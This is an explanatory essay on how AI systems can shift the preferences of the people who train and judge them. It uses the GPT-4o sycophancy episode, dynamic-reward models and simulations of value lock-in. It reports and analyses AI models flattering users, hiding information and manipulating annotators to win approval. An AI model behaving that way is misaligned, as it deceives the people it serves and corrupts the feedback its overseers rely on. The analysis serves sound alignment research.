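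OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains that the company trains its models with several weighted reward signals. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably made matters worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

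Suppose the old signals put a frank answer 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and three changes each reduce this lead by 0.4. With any one change, the frank answer is still 0.6 ahead, but with all three it is 0.2 behind. A developer who tested the changes separately would see nothing wrong. OpenAI gives no weights and no results from removing one change at a time, and it calls its explanation an early assessment, so it is hard to say how much of the problem came from the ratings.

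OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users given the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions. It has since said it will block a release over problems of this kind even when the A/B results look good.

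The A/B result is a problem for anyone who maintains a jury, because the sycophantic update might well have passed the blind comparison recommended in the previous section. People's immediate preference between answers is close to what the new reward signal measured.

### Preferences that the system can change

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The reward function never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this last assumption. In their dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), the person's way of evaluating things, θ, changes along with the state s. The transition probabilities are

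T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

and the reward is R_θ(s, a, s′). Here θ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Since the next θ can depend on the action a, the system can influence the person who judges it. Somebody then has to decide which θ should evaluate each step.

Suppose Ana shows a chatbot her business plan twice, and each time it can give a frank or a flattering answer. At first she prefers frankness, so a frank answer is worth 1 to her and a flattering one −1. A flattering answer makes her prefer flattery, after which a flattering answer is worth 2 and a frank one 0. A frank answer restores her original preference. The table shows the total reward from both answers, judged by her initial preferences, her preferences at the time of each answer, or her final preferences.

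| Answers | Initial | Current | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, frank | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Frank, flattering | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Flattering, frank | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Flattering, flattering | −2 | 1 | 4 |

If the system follows Ana's final preferences, it should flatter her twice, because afterwards she approves of all of it. Carroll and colleagues see standard RLHF as similar to this rule, since annotators judge an answer after reading it and a model can learn to win their approval by flattering them or hiding information.

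Current preferences favour frankness here, but only because the conversation is short. Over n steps, constant frankness earns a reward of n and constant flattery earns 2n − 3, so flattery earns more in conversations of four or more steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change between them. If the person's average reward would be higher after the change, a system that maximises current reward over a long enough period will bring the change about. Planning only one step ahead doesn't reliably prevent this. For instance, a short-sighted system chooses clickbait because it is rewarded immediately and the system ignores the later loss of the reader's trust.

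Following initial preferences protects Ana in this example only because she started out wanting frankness. If she had started out wanting flattery, an assistant using the same rule would flatter her both times, even if losing her savings between the two answers had changed her mind. The rule also doesn't always leave people as they were. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that served his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

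A frozen jury applies something like the initial rule, and a frequently refreshed one comes closer to the current rule. But refreshing the jury doesn't necessarily undo the AI system's earlier influence on people. Carroll and colleagues point out that once a system has changed someone's preferences, retraining on their new answers may just confirm the change.

They compare eight rules and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious rule allows an action only if every version of the person would prefer it to the system doing nothing, and in some of their examples this leaves doing nothing as the only option. We also can't choose a rule from the mathematics alone. If we keep the numbers in the table but replace flattery with piano lessons, which Ana dislikes at first and later loves, the system that changes her looks like a good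 teacher.

### Holding people to their past values

Value lock-in is the danger that an AI system keeps people attached to values they would otherwise have outgrown. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study it with a simulated population of 1,000 users, each with a personal assistant. A user's values are a list of 60 numbers. At every step they shift slightly at random, towards the average of the user's neighbours, towards the values that best suit current social conditions, and towards the assistant's model of the user. That model follows the rule

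M(t + 1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t),

where V is the user's values and λ is the assistant's learning rate. This is the exponential discounting of the NS-DPO section with γ = 1 − λ, so the default λ of 0.1 corresponds to a γ of 0.9.

The strength of the assistant's pull on the user is α. Tomašev and colleagues call it "alignment strength", which is confusing, because it measures how much the assistant influences the user and not how accurately it follows her wishes. They derive a formula for a single user and assistant when social conditions drift at a steady speed. If w is the rate at which the user learns from those conditions, she lags behind them by

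(α + λ) / (λw) steps.

With their default w of 0.05, the formula gives these lags:

| Assistant's pull (α) | Learning rate (λ) | User's lag, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 |

A strong pull does the most harm when the assistant's picture of the user is out of date, and faster learning removes much of that harm. The distance between user and assistant depends on λ but not on α. The assistant therefore seems equally well matched to its user in the second and third rows, although the user has fallen much further behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because in their model people stop using an assistant only when it no longer resembles them.

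The researchers simulated a sudden change in conditions with different values of α and λ, and measured how long the population took to regain 90% of its earlier well-being. Recovery slowed sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. After an extreme shock, a population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α = 0.5 remained badly adapted and kept using its assistants heavily.

The effect grows if social conditions depend on what people value. Suppose institutions move towards average opinion at the same rate as users learn from them. By the paper's formula, society then changes at a fraction of the speed that outside forces alone would produce: a half if assistants have no pull, a third with the default settings, and a sixth if α rises to 0.4.

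Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the assistant's pull whenever the user falls behind. In their simulation, this worked properly only if λ rose at the same time. Otherwise, the assistant's old model dragged the user back once the pull returned to normal. A real assistant would also need a way to tell that its user had fallen behind.

The direction of these results follows from the model's assumptions that the pull towards past values has no benefit and that social conditions always define the right values. If a society began to strip a minority of its rights, people who resisted would count as maladapted in the model. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that attachment to past values may protect people against some harmful changes. The useful finding is how strongly the damage depends on the learning rate, which a developer controls.

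### Following people wherever the system leads them

Fast updating can also reinforce changes that the chatbot itself caused. The model above leaves this out because its assistants only pull people backwards. Suppose that 40% of users prefer agreeable answers to frank ones, and in each wave the developer makes the same share of the chatbot's answers agreeable. This exposure converts some of the other users, so the share p grows by 0.1 × p × (1 − p) per wave. Over five waves, it rises to 42.4%, 44.8%, 47.3%, 49.8% and 52.3%. The jury is accurate and up to date in every wave, yet the chatbot caused the whole change. A sliding window would slow this but not stop it.

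Passing moods are easier to handle, because a developer can learn to ignore them by repeating questions over several waves, as the kidney-allocation study suggests. But a lasting change isn't necessarily a legitimate one. Someone whom a chatbot has flattered every day for a year may have developed a stable taste for flattery.

A developer could estimate how much of a change the chatbot caused by comparing its users with similar people who don't use it. If the preference for agreeable answers rises from 40% to 52% among users and from 40% to 43% among the others, about nine points of the rise may be due to the chatbot. People who choose to use a chatbot may differ from those who don't, so it would be better to assign users at random to different versions for several months, since an A/B test of a few days is too short.

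### Four policies towards change

The simplest policy is to follow measured opinion, whatever caused it. The best argument for this is that every alternative lets someone, usually the developer, decide which of other people's opinions count. Outside influence also isn't enough to discredit a change in opinion. Few people would want a jury to ignore the lasting shift in Americans' views on gay rights just because political leaders may have influenced it. However, the policy doesn't protect against the feedback loop above, and the company that profits from the chatbot can influence the opinions it promises to follow.

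Another policy is to follow only the changes that people endorse on reflection. An ambitious version is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Carroll and colleagues class it with rules that treat one set of preferences as the correct one, and object that somebody has to choose that set. A more modest version could have a developer show a juror her old and new answers side by side, give her the best arguments for each, and ask some weeks later which she stands by. This would filter out moods and misunderstandings, but might not filter out successful manipulation. In the two-step example, once Ana has learned to like flattery, she would endorse it on reflection too.

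A third approach is to model the direction in which values are moving, so that a system can anticipate moral change rather than lag behind it. ProgressGym, a project from 2024, is the best-known example. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the general form of such a model in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* and credit it to Qiu and colleagues. In this model, human values are a hidden state that changes over time, the system sees only indirect evidence of that state, and success is measured over the whole history of states and actions rather than at one moment.

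Forecasting is attractive because a jury that only tracks opinion will always be a little behind, and people in the past held many views that almost everyone now rejects. But if a developer extends the line through two survey waves to predict a third, the random error of her prediction is √5 ≈ 2.2 times that of a single wave, or about eight percentage points with 200 people per wave. A longer history reduces this error, but it doesn't show whether the trend is an improvement. If the chatbot is causing the trend, acting on the forecast would speed up the feedback loop.

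Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose governing the process of change instead of choosing whose preferences to satisfy. They argue that influence is unavoidable and often good, as in education, so AI systems should serve people's well-being within limits on how they may change them. They suggest five:

- A system should not set people's short-term wants against their longer-term goals and values.
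- People should not regret the outcome when they look back on it.
- The system's influence on their preferences should stay within a fixed budget.
- Factual errors that shape their preferences should not grow.
- When the system is unsure what someone wants, it should keep that person's options open.

The budget is the easiest to apply to an ensemble. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between people's expected preferences under the system and under some baseline. Kanwal and Tran require

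Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t.

They describe the second condition as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap at any moment. Suppose opinion would have stayed at 40% without the chatbot, and the developer sets B at 10 percentage points and δ_max at 5. The gaps in the feedback loop are 2.4, 4.8 and 7.3 points, so the chatbot breaks both limits in the third wave, before agreeable answers have majority support.

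Kanwal and Tran offer a framework without experiments and leave three important choices to later work: the baseline, the distance measure and the limits. For a teaching system, they suggest the right baseline may be a human tutor rather than no intervention. The second limit also relies on people's judgement at the end of the process, so it has the same weakness as the final-preference rule. The budget partly compensates by capping how much the system can change the person who does the judging.

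The four policies differ mainly in what may overrule a person's current preference. Nothing may under the first, the person's own later judgement may under the second, and a forecast may under the third. Constructive Alignment leaves preferences alone but gives somebody the power to set limits on the system. Developers can combine the policies, and a budget on influence seems a sensible addition to any of the other three.

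### What the annotators are there to do

The right policy also depends on why annotators' judgements count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to examine. They may supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may hold authority, so that their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree, much as a legislature's decision does. Coyne argues that annotators can have this authority only as a random or representative group, and only if the developer has agreed to it.

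Coyne uses these roles to work out how developers should select, instruct and check annotators, and how to combine their answers. Coyne recommends a separate process for each kind of question. The table's first two columns follow Coyne's examples, and the third extends the scheme to preference drift.

| Question | Annotators' role | If the jurors' answers change |
|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extending the designers' judgement | Follow the change only if the designers agree with it |
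| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | Follow it only if the jurors have learned something relevant |
| Is it offensive to repeat this song lyric? | Evidence about community standards | Follow it if a representative sample confirms it |
| Should the chatbot take a side in a political controversy? | Authority | Follow it even if the designers disagree |

A changed answer can therefore be a mistake to correct in one row and a decision to obey in another. If jurors are evidence about community standards, a change the chatbot caused is still a real change in those standards, and the developer has to decide separately whether to encourage it. If jurors hold authority, the chatbot's influence undermines that authority. Coyne argues that selecting and correcting annotators to agree with the designers destroys the independence their authority rests on. A chatbot that shapes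 its jurors' opinions would threaten that independence in much the same way.

Coyne places Jury Learning in the authority category because Gordon and colleagues present choosing jurors as deciding whose views should prevail. But their system lets the operator choose the jurors, which fits poorly with the requirement for a random or representative group. APA's random recruitment fits better if the people who accept resemble those who don't.

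Coyne leaves open whether confusion about roles helps to explain sycophancy. The GPT-4o episode suggests that it can. A thumbs-up is good evidence that someone liked an answer, but poor evidence that her business plan is sound or that she should act on an impulse. Separate processes could assess each of these questions, but somebody would still have to decide how much each one counts in training. Coyne suggests that the designers, experts or a representative panel could make this decision too. OpenAI made it alone in April 2025 when it added the new signal, and later accepted that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly.
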